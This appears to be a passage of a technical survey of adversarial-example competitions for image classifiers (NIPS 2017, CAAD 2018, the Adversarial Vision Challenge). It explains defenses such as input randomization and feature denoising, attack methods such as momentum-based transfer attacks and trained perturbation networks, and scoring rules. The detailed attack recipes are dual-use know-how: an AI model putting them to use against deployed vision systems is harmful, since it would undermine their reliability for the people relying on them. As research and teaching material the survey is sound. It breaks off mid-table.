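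The defense relies on a weakness of iterative attacks, which take many steps against one network and can fit their changes closely to that network and to the exact position of every pixel. Shifting or rescaling the image then makes those changes less effective. Xie and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images that all their networks classified correctly. They used DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, two iterative methods that look for a very small L2 change. Both reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 to 0%. When the same adversarial images went through the random operations first, accuracy was 98.3% for DeepFool and 96.9% for Carlini–Wagner.

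These conditions favored the defense, because an attack that stops soon after it crosses a class boundary is easy to undo. Contest attackers could use the whole budget. The random operations also helped much less against FGSM, raising the accuracy of Inception v3 only from 33.0% to 52.4% at a budget of 10. Xie and colleagues therefore combined them with the public network, which already resisted single-step attacks. Against FGSM at that budget, the network was 90.2% accurate alone and 94.3% with the operations.

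Not every kind of randomness was enough. Random changes in brightness raised the accuracy of Inception v3 under the Carlini–Wagner attack to only 34.5%, whereas enlarging the image from 330 to 331 pixels raised it to 97.8%. The change in geometry seems to have mattered more than the number of possible patterns.

Xie and colleagues also considered attackers who knew about the defense. They thought it computationally impossible to attack all 12,528 patterns at once, so they optimized the changes against 21. Under this version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the accuracy of Inception v3 with random operations fell to 62.9%, and that of the public network to 86.1%. An attacker only has to defeat enough patterns to make the defense fail most of the time, and optimizing against 21 had already lowered Inception v3's accuracy considerably.

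In the contest, resizing, padding, flipping and averaging raised the public network's score from 77.3% to 92.4%, which removed about two-thirds of its errors. Both entries used the same network against the same attacks, so the processing must account for the gain, but the result does not separate the effects of the four operations. The gain also depends on the attacks, many of which targeted the network without this processing and could be spoiled by even a small shift of the image. Making 30 predictions per image increased the typical time for a batch from 17 to 126 seconds.

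### Median filtering and random noise

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who competed alone as erko and came fourth, used an even simpler operation, replacing each pixel value with the median of a 2 × 2 window. Median filters remove isolated specks without blurring edges too much. His defense then passed the filtered image to several public networks with adversarial training and averaged their predictions.

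In the report by Kurakin and colleagues, Berdibekov describes testing the filter on adversarial examples made with a modified Carlini–Wagner attack, which could change each pixel value by at most 16. He generated one set using seven networks with ordinary training and another using nine networks, four of them adversarially trained. None of the attacks took the filter into account. The table gives error rates without and with the filter.

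| Classifier | Attack on seven ordinary networks | Attack on nine networks of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4, ordinary training | 80.6% → 75.6% | 62.5% → 57.5% |
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 100% → 97.5% | 99.4% → 95.6% |
| Public Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 23.8% → 30.6% | 95.0% → 39.4% |
| Four adversarially trained networks, averaged | 28.8% → 35.0% | 99.4% → 43.1% |

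The filter made a large difference only when an adversarially trained network faced an attack computed from such networks. It cut the error of the four-network ensemble from 99.4% to 43.1%, but that of Inception v4 only from 62.5% to 57.5%. Inception v3 gained almost nothing either, even though it was one of the attacker's nine surrogates, so Inception v4's absence from that set probably doesn't explain its small gain. Against the attack computed from ordinary networks, the filtered ensemble did slightly worse than the unfiltered one.

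Every percentage in Berdibekov's results is a multiple of 1/160, which suggests that the test set had only 160 images. The drop from 99.4% to 43.1% is far too large to be due to chance, but the five-point change for Inception v4 amounts to eight images.

Berdibekov speculated that the filter was not really cleaning the images. Gradient masking is one possible explanation for its effect. Changes computed from the gradients of an adversarially trained network may work only at nearly exact pixel values, so slight smoothing would undo them. If so, the filter protected the ensemble mainly from attackers who had used its networks without allowing for the filter. Berdibekov reported that the best attacks in the contest produced smoother changes, which fooled defenses of this kind 50% to 60% of the time.

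According to Tramèr and colleagues, Rafael Moraes's entry perturbed each image with random noise, rather than smoothing it, before passing it to the public Inception ResNet v2. They do not specify the type or amount of noise. The entry took 17 seconds for a typical batch, the same as the network alone, so it probably classified each image only once. It came 24th by average score but had the highest worst-case score in the contest, 53.6%.

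### The two-bit defense

Sharma and colleagues, who placed third in CAAD 2018, also put processing that took little computation in front of public networks. A computer stores each pixel value from 0 to 255 as eight bits, and their defense kept only the two most significant. This leaves four levels, with values from 0 to 63 becoming 0, values from 64 to 127 becoming 64, and so on. The team then passed the coarse image to all five public networks with adversarial training, without averaging over random patterns. It expected these networks to cope with the loss of detail better than ordinary ones.

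Sharma and colleagues argued that this would remove the attacker's changes, because no change could exceed 32 and each level covered 64 values. But it removes only some changes and enlarges others. If an attacker raises a value from 70 to 102, both become 64 and the change disappears. Raising a value from 100 to 128 moves the coarse value from 64 to 128, so a change of 28 becomes a change of 64. An attacker can push any value between 64 and 191 across a boundary in one direction. The defense therefore disrupted attacks that ignored the boundaries, but it could not guarantee that an attacker's changes would be removed.

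The team improved it in two steps and measured the following accuracies on the 1,000 development images. The 2017 attack is a slightly shortened version of TSAIL's winning attack, run with the larger 2018 budget.

| Version | Clean images | TSAIL's 2017 attack | The team's own non-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits only | 89.3% | 39.6% | 2.0% |
| With random noise | 85.1% | 44.2% | 23.8% |
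| With random noise and the label "jigsaw puzzle" avoided | 85.1% | 44.2% | 42.0% |

The code page of the team, which competed as ysharma1126, shows that the defense first added mild random noise and later reduced values to two bits. Because the noise came before the reduction, it could push values near a boundary to either side and so disturb the attacker's pattern.

The second step countered the team's own attack, which made classifiers label almost every image a jigsaw puzzle. If that label came first, the defense chose the second most probable class instead. This raised accuracy against the attack from 23.8% to 42.0%, so the correct label must often have been in second place. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was possible only because they knew the attack perfectly. The step was useful in the contest, where their attack was the best in the non-targeted track, but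 it would not help against an attack that produced some other label.

Even with the patch, the defense's final score was under 10%. The team had tuned it against only a few of the 48 attacks.

TSAIL's defense came second with 40.8%. GeekPwn named the team's members but not their method. Dong Yinpeng, Pang Tianyu and their instructor Zhu Jun had all been on the 2017 team, but GeekPwn did not list Liao and Liang, who led the denoiser paper. The score is therefore not evidence about how well the guided denoiser held up in 2018.

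### Feature denoising and adversarial training

The winner of CAAD 2018 also tried to remove noise, but inside the classifier instead of in the image. In their work on feature denoising, Xie and colleagues compared a network's internal feature maps for clean and adversarial images. A feature map is a grid of numbers that shows how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position in an image. The strong responses were mostly on the object in clean images, but also appeared across irrelevant background in adversarial ones.

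They therefore added denoising blocks between the layers of the classifier. The best version used non-local means, a method that replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of the features at all positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

Here *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the lists of feature values at positions *i* and *j*, *yᵢ* is the denoised result, *f* sets the weight of each position and *C* scales the sum. In the version that they call Gaussian, the weights depend on how similar two positions are:

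$$f(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\theta(x_i)^{\mathsf T}\phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad C(x) = \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)$$

θ and φ are learned linear transformations, and *d* is the number of feature values at each position. Dividing by *C* makes the weights add up to 1. This is the same calculation as self-attention in the transformer networks used for machine translation.

Suppose a position has a feature value of 9, two similar positions have values of 5 and 4, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 6.3, so the isolated high value has come down. Averaging can also weaken real features, however, so each block adds a processed version of the average to the original input instead of replacing it:

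$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

The matrix *W* is a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the feature values at one position without involving its neighbors. The network learns *W* during training, which determines how much of the average to add and how to combine its feature values. A residual connection carries *xᵢ* forward unchanged, preserving information that the averaging might remove.

When Xie and colleagues removed the 1 × 1 convolution from their denoising blocks, accuracy under a 100-step white-box PGD attack fell from 45.5% to 36.8%. When they removed the residual connection, the training loss did not decrease at all. They also tried simpler filters, including the mean and the median of a 3 × 3 neighborhood. To check that the benefit did not come only from making the network larger, they tested blocks that contained the 1 × 1 convolution but no denoising. In the white-box tests, blocks with any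 type of filter did better than blocks without one.

Averaging does not reliably remove adversarial noise, because an attacker can coordinate the changes at different positions. The team therefore trained the denoising blocks and the rest of the classifier together on adversarial examples. Before each weight update, it ran a PGD attack on the current network, including these blocks, so the attack changed as the network did. TSAIL had trained its denoiser on a fixed collection of attacks.

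Before each training update, the PGD attack took 30 steps of size 1, within a budget of 16, toward a randomly chosen wrong class. It started from a random point within the budget for 80% of the batches and from the clean image for the other 20%. Each batch held 4,096 images, all adversarial, with 32 on each of 128 graphics processors. Training lasted 110 passes through ImageNet, or about 34,000 updates.

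This made training take roughly 30 times as much computation as usual. Without the denoising blocks, a ResNet-101 took about 38 hours to train on the 128 processors and a ResNet-152 about 52 hours. The longer run amounts to more than 6,600 processor-hours, or about nine months on a single processor. Facebook had enough hardware to train this way. Other teams did not, which had led them to add processing that needed little computation to publicly available models.

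Most of the models in the paper had four denoising blocks, one at the end of each main stage of the network. The contest entry used ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block (the basic unit of such networks) and slightly different training settings. It classified each image once, using a single network and no random patterns.

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images. A ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks classified 65.3% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly after adversarial training, compared with 79.1% after ordinary training. In its authors' test, random resizing and padding had lowered the clean accuracy of the public Inception ResNet v2 by less than one percentage point. NIPS 2017 used an average score, so a large loss of clean accuracy could have kept a defense from winning. The all-or-nothing score of CAAD 2018 made some loss worth accepting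 in exchange for resistance to the strongest attacks.

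## How the leading attacks of NIPS 2017 and CAAD 2018 worked

Most of the leading attacks changed an image in repeated gradient steps, computed on several public networks at once. Many defenses contained the same networks, so attackers often had the exact weights of part of their target. The main alternative was to train a network in advance to produce the changes. One such network came fourth in NIPS 2017. The winner of the non-targeted track in CAAD 2018, when attackers had much less time per image, also used one.

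### The choice of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed attacking several surrogates together in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, the first extensive study of transfer between large networks. In each step, the attacker combines the surrogates' outputs or losses, computes the gradient of the result and uses it to change the image.

According to Sharma and colleagues, TSAIL chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them. The table lists the surrogates of four of the five best non-targeted attacks of 2017.

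| Entry | Networks with ordinary training | Networks with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL (1st) | Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception ResNet v2, a ResNet | Inception v3 (three versions), Inception ResNet v2 |
| Sangxia (2nd) | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, Xception | Inception v3 (one version), Inception ResNet v2 |
| iwiwi (4th) | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2, ResNet-50, VGG-16 | Inception v3 (three versions), Inception ResNet v2 |
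| toshi_k (5th) | Inception v3 | Inception v3 (one version), Inception ResNet v2 |

All four attacks targeted the public Inception ResNet v2 model trained with ensemble adversarial training. The four best defenses all used this model, according to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019).

Tests by TSAIL's members show how much this overlap helped attackers. In *Discovering Adversarial Examples with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) crafted images against six networks, at a budget of 16, and tested them on the public network, which was not one of the six. The images fooled it 23.3% of the time. In another test, the public network was one of eight surrogates, and its error rate was 98.1%. The two tests used different images and different other surrogates, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Much of an attack's score in the contest therefore came from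 white-box success against a network that the attacker had correctly guessed was part of the defense, reduced by whatever processing the defender had put in front of that network.

### TSAIL's momentum method

TSAIL won both attack tracks in 2017 with a modified version of iterative FGSM. Instead of following only the current gradient, the attack keeps a running total *g* of the gradients so far and follows the sign of that total:

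$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}), \qquad g_0 = 0, \quad x_0 = x, \quad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{T}$$

*T* is the number of steps. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over. With μ = 0, the method reduces to iterative FGSM, and with μ = 1, which TSAIL used, every earlier gradient keeps its full weight. The division scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1. Without it, a step with an unusually large gradient could dominate the total.

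For example, suppose one pixel value starts at 100, with a budget of 16 and four steps, so each step moves it by 4. An image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so after the division the gradient's entries average about 4 millionths in size. The table uses invented gradients, given in millionths.

| Step | Gradient | Value under iterative FGSM | Running total | Value with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
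| 1 | +6 | 104 | +6 | 104 |
| 2 | −2 | 100 | +4 | 108 |
| 3 | +3 | 104 | +7 | 112 |
| 4 | −4 | 100 | +3 | 116 |

Iterative FGSM reverses direction at every step and ends where it started. With momentum, the total stays positive and the value moves as far as the budget allows. Momentum still responds to a lasting change of direction, since a fifth gradient of −5 would bring the total to −2 and the value would start to fall. For simplicity, the example gives both methods the same gradients. In a real attack, the two methods' images would differ after the second step, and so would their gradients.

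Dong and colleagues argue that different networks have similar but not identical class boundaries, so a plain iterative attack can end up in a small region where only the surrogate makes a mistake. Steadier steps help the attack get past such regions. They found that momentum did make successive steps point in more similar directions. Their other, simpler explanation, which the example illustrates, is that steady movement produces a larger L2 change within the same L∞ budget, and larger changes may transfer better.

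In one experiment, they attacked eight surrogate networks at a budget of 16 and tested the resulting images on two others, VGG-16 and DenseNet. The table gives error rates on 1,000 images.

| Attack | Steps | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 61.6% | 56.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 4 | 59.5% | 63.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 20 | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 4 | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| Momentum | 20 | 77.9% | 82.9% |

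After 20 steps, iterative FGSM and the momentum attack both fooled every surrogate on at least 97% of images. But the extra steps made iterative FGSM transfer worse, while the momentum attack transferred slightly better. An attacker using momentum could therefore use the available time for more steps without losing transfer.

### Combining the surrogates

TSAIL combined its surrogates by averaging their logits:

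$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Here *l*ₖ is the output of the *k*-th of *K* networks and *w*ₖ is its weight. The attack converts the average into probabilities and computes a single loss from them. An attacker could instead average the networks' probabilities, or compute a loss for each network and average the losses.

Whether the attacker averages losses or logits matters because the gradient of the usual loss contains the prediction error, which for the true class is 1 minus the probability the network gives it. A network that still gives the true label a probability of 99.9% has an error of 0.001, while one that has fallen to 40% has an error of 0.6. Averaging losses therefore gives the second network's gradient 600 times the weight of the first's, although the first network is the one the attacker still needs to fool. Averaging logits gives all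 the networks one shared error, so their influence depends on the weights the attacker chooses.

Dong and colleagues compared the methods by attacking three ordinary networks and testing on a fourth. When the attacks used momentum, averaging logits fooled the fourth network 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points more often than averaging probabilities, and 4.4 to 8.7 points more often than averaging losses. Adding momentum to an attack that already averaged logits raised its success rate by 15.8 to 26.1 points, so momentum contributed more than the choice of what to average.

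In the contest's non-targeted track, TSAIL's attack took ten steps and used eight surrogate models. Seven had a weight of 1/7.25 (about 13.8%) each, and the eighth, an Inception v3 with single-step adversarial training, had a weight of 0.25/7.25 (about 3.4%). Kurakin and colleagues list one of the surrogates as a ResNet-101, but Dong and colleagues list it as a ResNet-152.

### Random transformations and smoothed gradients

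Sangxia Huang, who worked at Sony Mobile and competed alone, came within half a percentage point of TSAIL in the non-targeted track without using momentum. He looked for changes that would still work after someone had slightly distorted the image:

$$\max_{\lVert x^{adv} - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[J\big(f_i(T_\theta(x^{adv})),\, \hat{y}\big)\Big]$$

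The *f*ᵢ are the surrogates, and *T*_θ is a random projective transformation, which can rotate, stretch, skew or tilt the image but keeps straight lines straight. Attackers did not receive the true labels, so ŷ is the label that a public classifier gives the original image. The exact average over all transformations is hard to compute, so Huang averaged the gradients from a few random ones.

He also changed the set of surrogates during the attack. Ordinary networks usually gave a wrong label after three or four steps, while adversarially trained ones took longer. Continuing to attack a fooled network used computing time for little benefit, so he left such networks out of the later steps. Huang found the schedule and step sizes by trial and error on the development images.

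At a budget of 16, his attack succeeded on 87.4% of images against the public Inception ResNet v2, one of his surrogates. Against two ensemble-trained versions of Inception v3 that were not surrogates, it succeeded on 62.8% and 58.1%. Dong and colleagues' momentum attack fooled the same two networks on 37.6% and 40.3% of images, also without using them as surrogates. The two tests used different images and surrogates, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the transformations helped against unfamiliar networks.

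The fifth-place entry, from toshi_k, used only three surrogates and 15 steps. It stood out for smoothing the gradient across the image before each step, as toshi-k (2017) explains in *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*. Smoothing replaces each gradient value with an average over nearby pixels, so neighboring pixels tend to move in the same direction. A median filter or a slight resizing is less likely to remove the resulting soft blotches than fine noise. In the non-targeted track, the surrogates were easy enough to fool that toshi-k could smooth heavily and still fool them.

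Kurakin and colleagues also computed how often each non-targeted attack fooled the defense that resisted it best. Huang's attack had the highest rate in the contest, 34.1%, while toshi_k's reached 33.2% and TSAIL's only 13.6%. Each figure depends on a single defense, but both high rates came from attacks designed to keep working after the image was processed.

### A network trained to attack

The iwiwi team, from Preferred Networks, did not search for a new perturbation for each image. It trained a network *a*, with weights θₐ, to output one directly:

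$$x^{adv} = \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + a(x;\, \theta_a)\big)$$

This formula puts pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. In each training step, the attacking network altered an image and a public classifier labelled the result. The team then backpropagated the classifier's loss through the image into the attacking network and adjusted θₐ to raise that loss. The same training covered all eight surrogates.

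The design followed earlier adversarial transformation networks, which also learn to produce adversarial examples. According to iwiwi's code page, *nips17 adversarial attack*, the team used a much larger network and more computing power. Takuya Akiba says in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that training ran on 128 graphics processors, with different ones handling different surrogates.

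The earlier design tried to keep the change to the image small, whereas the contest set a firm limit on its size. The iwiwi network therefore produced 13 perturbations, one for each whole-number limit from 4 to 16, and the attack used the one that matched the limit in force. The network also received the gradient of the image, computed on the public Inception ResNet v2, as an input. The attack therefore still needed a gradient, but not a new one for each of ten or more steps.

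The network learned to flatten fine textures, such as a panda's fur, and to add patterns like the edges of puzzle pieces. Many classifiers then labelled the images "jigsaw puzzle". Akiba notes that the team had rewarded the network only for causing errors, not for producing this label. The patterns apparently exploited a weakness that many ImageNet classifiers shared. The attack seems to have been especially effective against strong defenses, since a participant's alternative ranking put it first.

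### Why targeted attacks did not transfer in 2017

Targeted attacks did much worse than non-targeted ones. TSAIL's targeted attack made defenses give the chosen label in 40.2% of cases, while its non-targeted attack caused errors in 78.2%. Every targeted attack also had a worst-case score of zero, because at least one defense it faced did not give the chosen label for any of the 5,000 images.

A non-targeted attack only has to move the image out of the region of the true class. That region is fairly similar across networks, but the direction that leads to one particular wrong class varies much more. The FatFingers team, which came third in the targeted track, computed ten-step attacks on single networks and tested them on many others. The attacks lowered the other networks' accuracy but almost never produced the chosen label.

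More surrogates and a larger perturbation budget helped only a little. Dong and colleagues ran a 20-step targeted attack on six surrogate networks with a budget of 48, three times the contest's maximum. Its success rate was at least 99.5% against the surrogates. Against networks outside the set, it was 11.4% to 17.6% for ordinary networks and less than 1% for adversarially trained ones.

TSAIL therefore gave up on transfer in this track and concentrated on networks that defenders were likely to use. At a budget of 4, it attacked only two, weighting Inception v3 at 1/3 and the public Inception ResNet v2 at 2/3. At larger budgets, it attacked five networks but gave these two a weight of 4/11 each. Each step took less time with fewer networks, so the attack could take 40 steps with two and 20 with five.

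The team also replaced the sign function with a finer rule:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})}{\mathrm{std}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{target})\big)}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{Clip}_{[-2,2]}\big(\mathrm{round}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

Here std is the standard deviation of the gradient's entries. A pixel value with a running total of 0.3 does not change, one with a total of 1.2 moves by one step, and one with a total of 3.4 moves by two steps. The sign function would move all three by the same amount.

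Huang had to drop his random transformations in the targeted track because, with them, even his surrogates usually output a wrong label other than the chosen one. The entry from toshi_k, ninth in this track, used much lighter smoothing than in the non-targeted track because smoothing sometimes reduced the attack's success.

FatFingers averaged the surrogates' losses, which works better in a targeted attack than in a non-targeted one. If one network gives the target label a probability of 0.98 and another gives it 0.02, the average probability is 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. That loss would barely rise even if the second network's probability fell to zero. The average of the two losses is 1.97, almost all of it from the second network, so the attack keeps trying to raise that network's probability for the target label.

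The team also left out any surrogate that already gave the chosen label with enough confidence:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_{tk}\,\nabla_x J_k(x_t, y_{target})\Big)\Big\}$$

*M* is the number of surrogates, and δₜₖ is 1 if the attack includes network *k* at step *t* and 0 otherwise. FatFingers either fixed these values in advance or set them during the attack by checking each network's loss. *Iterative Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (Jiayang Liu, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu, 2018) describes an almost identical attack on six networks, which came fifth in the targeted track of CAAD 2018.

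### Perturbation networks in CAAD 2018

The tighter time limit of CAAD 2018 favored networks trained in advance. Sharma and colleagues won the non-targeted track by taking a network built for a perturbation budget of 16 and doubling its output. They had no resources to train such a network for targeted attacks, so they probably used iwiwi's published network for the non-targeted track.

They tested it on the 1,000 development images against public networks, the two best defenses of 2017 and two defenses of their own. One of their own defenses was the two-bit defense. The other combined random resizing and padding with "dropout", which removed a random tenth of the pixel values and filled the gaps by smoothing. It then passed the image to the public Inception ResNet v2 and to NASNet, a newer network with ordinary training. The table gives the error rates.

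| Target | Clean images | FGSM on Inception v3 | TSAIL's 2017 attack, 7 steps | Doubled perturbation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 3.1% | 72.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Public Inception ResNet v2 | 3.5% | 15.2% | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| NASNet | 1.9% | 33.9% | 92.9% | 100% |
| TSAIL's 2017 defense | 1.7% | 18.6% | 69.9% | 100% |
| iyswim's 2017 defense | 2.9% | 14.6% | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| Two-bit defense | 10.7% | 26.7% | 60.4% | 98.0% |
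| Resizing with dropout | 22.2% | 46.2% | 60.8% | 66.7% |

Processing the image first helped defenders against the momentum attack, which fooled the public network on 98.5% of unprocessed images but 71.5% of those that had been randomly resized and padded. The perturbation network removed that advantage, and it succeeded on every image against NASNet, which was not one of its surrogates. However, both attacks' surrogates included two of the four classifiers in TSAIL's defense, and TSAIL had trained its denoisers on changes of at most 16. The results therefore do not show that the 2017 defenses would have failed as badly under the 2017 budget.

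The larger budget seems to have especially suited trained networks. *Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network* (Xiaoyi Dong, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu, 2018) compared one with the momentum attack at budgets from 1 to 32. Against a network outside the surrogate set, the momentum attack's success rate rose roughly in proportion to the budget. The trained network's success rate rose much faster, overtook the momentum attack's above a budget of 8 and reached 99%. This may explain why iwiwi came only fourth in 2017, when half of the possible budgets were 8 or less.

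Their attack also added random noise to each altered image during training, before the surrogate saw it, so that the network would learn changes that survived processing. They trained it on Inception v3 alone and tested it at a budget of 16. The noise raised its success rate, the share of images whose predicted label changed, from 58% to 83% against one ensemble-trained version of Inception v3 and from 47% to 80% against another. The momentum attack's rates were 13% and 11%.

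When the researchers enlarged the altered images, shrank them and returned them to their original size, the attack's success rate against an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 still fell from 93% to 34%. That was higher than the momentum attack's 25%.

For the contest, Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues trained their attack on ten networks and limited how much it could gain from any network it had already fooled, much as FatFingers had done. They report that two versions of the attack took second and third place in the non-targeted track. GeekPwn's list has Labmem2018 and TSAIL in those places, so the paper may use other team names or a different ranking.

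### Targeted transfer under the 2018 time limit

Sharma and colleagues had no trained network for the targeted track, so they tried two ways of making the momentum attack transfer. One was to pass the image through iyswim's random resizing and padding before computing each gradient. The other was to smooth the gradient, as toshi_k had done in 2017. They used a Gaussian filter, which gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones.

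The time limit allowed about ten steps, but the team also tested up to 1,000 to see what was possible without the limit. The table shows how often each target model gave the chosen label. Inception v3 and the public Inception ResNet v2 were surrogates, but NASNet was not.

| Attack | Steps | Inception v3 | Public Inception ResNet v2 | NASNet | TSAIL's 2017 defense | iyswim's 2017 defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
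| Momentum | 10 | 99.7% | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 10 | 73.5% | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothing | 10 | 99.8% | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both | 10 | 98.1% | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 100% | 96.4% | 0.52% | 0% | 0.84% |
| With random resizing | 100 | 97.4% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 16.2% | 46.4% |
| With random resizing | 1,000 | 100% | 91.7% | 71.5% | 68.9% | 90.5% |

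The momentum attack alone did not transfer even after 1,000 steps. Random resizing made transfer possible but needed at least 100 steps, because each gradient came from a different version of the image. Smoothing worked within ten steps and only slightly lowered the success rate against the surrogates. It raised the success rate against TSAIL's defense from 0% to 62.9%. TSAIL had trained its denoisers mostly on unsmoothed iterative attacks, which may be why the denoisers did not remove the smoother changes.

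Transfer only partly explains the high rates against iyswim's defense, because the attacks with random resizing used the same operations as the defense, and the defense's classifier was one of the surrogates. NASNet is a better test of transfer, and the two methods combined reached 45.9% against it. At ten steps, no attack succeeded on more than 0.15% of images against the team's own defenses.

Sharma and colleagues say the effect of smoothing is not well understood. For the contest, they combined the two methods but applied the random resizing in only half of the steps, to keep success against the surrogates high. They also replaced the 2017 surrogates with all five public adversarially trained networks, because they expected few defenders to use an ordinary Inception v3. The table therefore describes an attack closely related to the winning entry but not identical to it.

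Later work confirmed that short attacks had made targeted transfer look harder than it was. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a 2021 review which found that even iterative FGSM transferred well given enough steps and simple aids to transfer. The review also recommended raising the target's logit directly, because the usual loss produces smaller gradients as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target label. *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020) explains that when gradients shrink, momentum gives old gradients more weight than new ones, which makes successive changes too similar.

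*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports results for the logit method on the 1,000 development images from NIPS 2017. For one pair of networks, targeted success rose from 31.4% after 20 steps to 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. For another pair it rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%, so the choice of surrogate still mattered a great deal.

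## Rules and standings of the Adversarial Vision Challenge

Brendel and colleagues planned the Adversarial Vision Challenge as a follow-up to NIPS 2017 in which attackers could target individual models. Their main objection to the 2017 format was that generic adversarial images are much easier to resist than images made for one model. In the 2017 contest, the public ensemble-trained network came only 56th, and the leading attacks fooled it most of the time. Brendel and colleagues were therefore generous in thinking the contest had shown that ensemble adversarial training could stop transfer attacks, but their main objection did not depend on this.

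To address this, the organizers let attack programs send the model up to 1,000 images of their choice for each photograph and see the model's label for each one.

### What 1,000 labels are worth

The organizers described the contest as falling between the NIPS 2017 contest and the Robust Vision Benchmark, an open-ended ranking that three of them had started in August 2017. Attacks in the benchmark can use a model's gradients and its confidence in each class. The organizers did not consider this a realistic security scenario, and a defense can make both kinds of information useless to an attacker without becoming more robust. Labels are harder to hide because a classifier has to return them to be useful.

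A thousand labels still give an attacker far less information than a gradient would. An image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so testing each one separately would take more than twelve times the permitted number of queries. Most of those tests would reveal nothing, since a small change to one value rarely changes the label. Attackers therefore needed a good guess about the direction of the change before their first query, and most of the leading teams got this guess from surrogate models. They then used the queries to find out which guesses worked on the target model and how small they could make the change. Defenses in this contest faced attacks partly fitted to them, but nothing close to a white-box attack.

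### Images and time limits

The organizers chose Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. The full ImageNet would have needed more computing power than many entrants had, and CIFAR-10's even smaller images are often hard for people to recognize. For testing, the organizers collected new photographs, released 500 of them for development and kept the rest secret.

It is unclear how many images the organizers kept secret. They proposed 4,500, but the final report by Brendel and colleagues gives 600. The procedure in the same report required 900, with a different set of 200 in each of two development rounds and 500 unused images in the final.

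A model had 40 milliseconds to classify an image on an NVIDIA Tesla K80, the processor also used in the NIPS 2017 contest. Defenses in that contest had 125 times as long per image, but their images had about 22 times as many pixels. An attack had 900 seconds for ten images, or 90 seconds each. An attack that used all 1,000 queries for an image on the slowest permitted model spent 40 seconds waiting for answers and had 50 seconds left for its own computation.

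### Scoring by distance

The contest set no limit on the size of a perturbation. Almost any classifier will mislabel an image that has been changed enough, so the organizers measured how large the change had to be. According to Ecosyste.ms' *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a copy of the organizers' code page, they scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1 before computing the L2 distance. A distance of 1 therefore equals 255 on the scale from 0 to 255. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves each pixel value by about 2.3 levels.

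Let *S* be the set of test images, *A*₅ the five best non-targeted attacks and *M*₅ the five best models. Let ŝₐ(*s*, *m*) be the adversarial example that attack *a* finds for image *s* and model *m*. The distance is:

$$d_a(s,m) = \lVert \hat{s}_a(s,m) - s\rVert_2$$

A model's score was the median, over all images, of the smallest distance that any of the five attacks achieved:

$$\text{ModelScore}(m) = \operatorname*{median}_{s\in S}\;\min_{a\in A_5} d_a(s,m)$$

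An attack's score was the median of its distances over all images and all five models:

$$\text{AttackScore}(a) = \operatorname*{median}_{s\in S,\; m\in M_5} d_a(s,m)$$

Higher scores were better for models and worse for attacks. The targeted track used the same formula as the non-targeted one, except that an attack succeeded only if the model gave the chosen wrong label.

If an attack failed to fool the model, the organizers recorded the distance from the photograph to a uniform grey image. That distance is at most about 55 if the grey is halfway between black and white. If a model returned an error for a valid image, the attack counted as successful. If the model got the unaltered photograph wrong, the distance was zero, according to *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, the contest page on its host platform, AIcrowd.

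This invented example has one model, five images and the five attacks A to E. The model misclassifies the second image even when it is unaltered, and attack D fails on the fourth image.

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 30 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
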